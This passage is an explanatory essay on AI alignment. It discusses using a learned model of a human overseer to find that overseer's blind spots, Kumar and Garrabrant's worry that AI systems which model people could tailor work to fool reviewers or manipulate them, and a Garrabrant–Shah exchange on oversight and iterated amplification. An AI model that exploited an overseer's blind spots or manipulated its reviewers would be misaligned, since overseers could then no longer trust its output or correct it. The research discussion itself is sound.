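Examining the inside of H′ might also reveal H's weak points, though this is speculation. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds a feature in H′ that becomes active when a brochure quotes grateful patients, and that strengthening this feature makes H′ approve bad advice. The researchers could then write several such brochures and see whether H approves bad advice in them too. This method might also reveal a strange weak point that nobody would think to test, such as "not playing solitaire".

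The match between Centaur's activity and human brain activity gives some reason to hope that an imitation resembles people in more than its answers. But similar activity doesn't prove that Centaur reaches its answers the same way a person does. The search could suggest what to test, as trying out questions on H′ could, but we would still have to test H.

A more ambitious version would compare what the internal activity of H′ indicates is true with what H′ predicts H will say. Lang and Forré mention research in which a model's internal activity indicates that a statement is false even though the model's output treats it as true. If the internal activity of H′ indicates that a brochure is misleading, but H′ predicts that H will believe it, the researchers may have found one of H's blind spots. They could then warn H, but an attacker with access to H′ could use the same method to write a misleading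 brochure that H would believe.

### Models that know how to fool people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant give several reasons to be wary of AI systems that learn about people at all. Kumar was a researcher at DeepMind, and Garrabrant worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI alignment.

Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. If it has detailed information about transport but none about people, a design that looks good to human reviewers probably is good. If it also has information about what reviewers like, the design may be tailored to please them, so their approval is weaker evidence that it is good. If 90% of the system's designs are good, and reviewers approve 95% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, about 98% of the approved designs are good. But if the system can make reviewers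 approve everything, their approval adds no information, and only 90% of the approved designs are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry that a small bug could lead a system with an accurate model of people to manipulate them. If a programming error reversed the system's goal, it could use the model to find outcomes people would hate. A detailed enough model of a person might even be able to suffer. The two want more research on systems that avoid such models, though they admit it is hard to get useful work from an AI without teaching it something about the people it works for. They think designers who do use models of people should make those models very good.

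In a later conversation with Rohin Shah, Garrabrant said his main concern had become oversight. Inspectors might learn to tell whether an AI is thinking about physics or about people. But if the AI is supposed to think about people, inspectors would have to tell whether it is trying to help those people or manipulate them, and he expected that to be much harder.

Shah first argued that what an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task, so iterated amplification could train a physics system that learned little about them. Garrabrant pointed out that human overseers judge how a system reasons as well as its results, and Shah agreed that this would teach the system a good deal about them. But he didn't think this was a reason to give up human oversight. Without it, the system's reasoning would have to develop through something like evolution, and nobody might understand it. If the system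 became powerful enough and sought more resources, it could also learn about people on its own. Shah thought that approaches like iterated amplification were more than a hundred times as likely to work.

Iterated amplification can't completely avoid the risk of manipulation, because H′ is a model of a person. A belief model adds a record of what that person overlooks, which is what a manipulator would want to know. But Lang and Forré's method rewards the AI for what its answers actually contain, so if the belief model is accurate, the AI gains no reward by fooling H. Training on H's uncorrected ratings rewards any trick that works on H, even if nobody has studied H's weaknesses. I think this makes the research worth doing, as long as the designers keep its results away from the system in training. They can't withhold everything, since language models' training data already includes a great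 deal about human psychology.

Garrabrant suggested that iterated amplification, done properly, should work almost as well with well-meaning aliens in place of the human overseers. For questions about human society, the tree could also include people, but only the aliens would split up the problems. He wasn't sure he was right. If he is, the overseers' answers could consist mostly of general methods, and a model trained on them would learn less about people. But another participant thought that human overseers are there partly to supply wishes too obvious to mention. For example, an alien adviser might not guess that a man who asks about eye surgery still wants to be able to drive at night.
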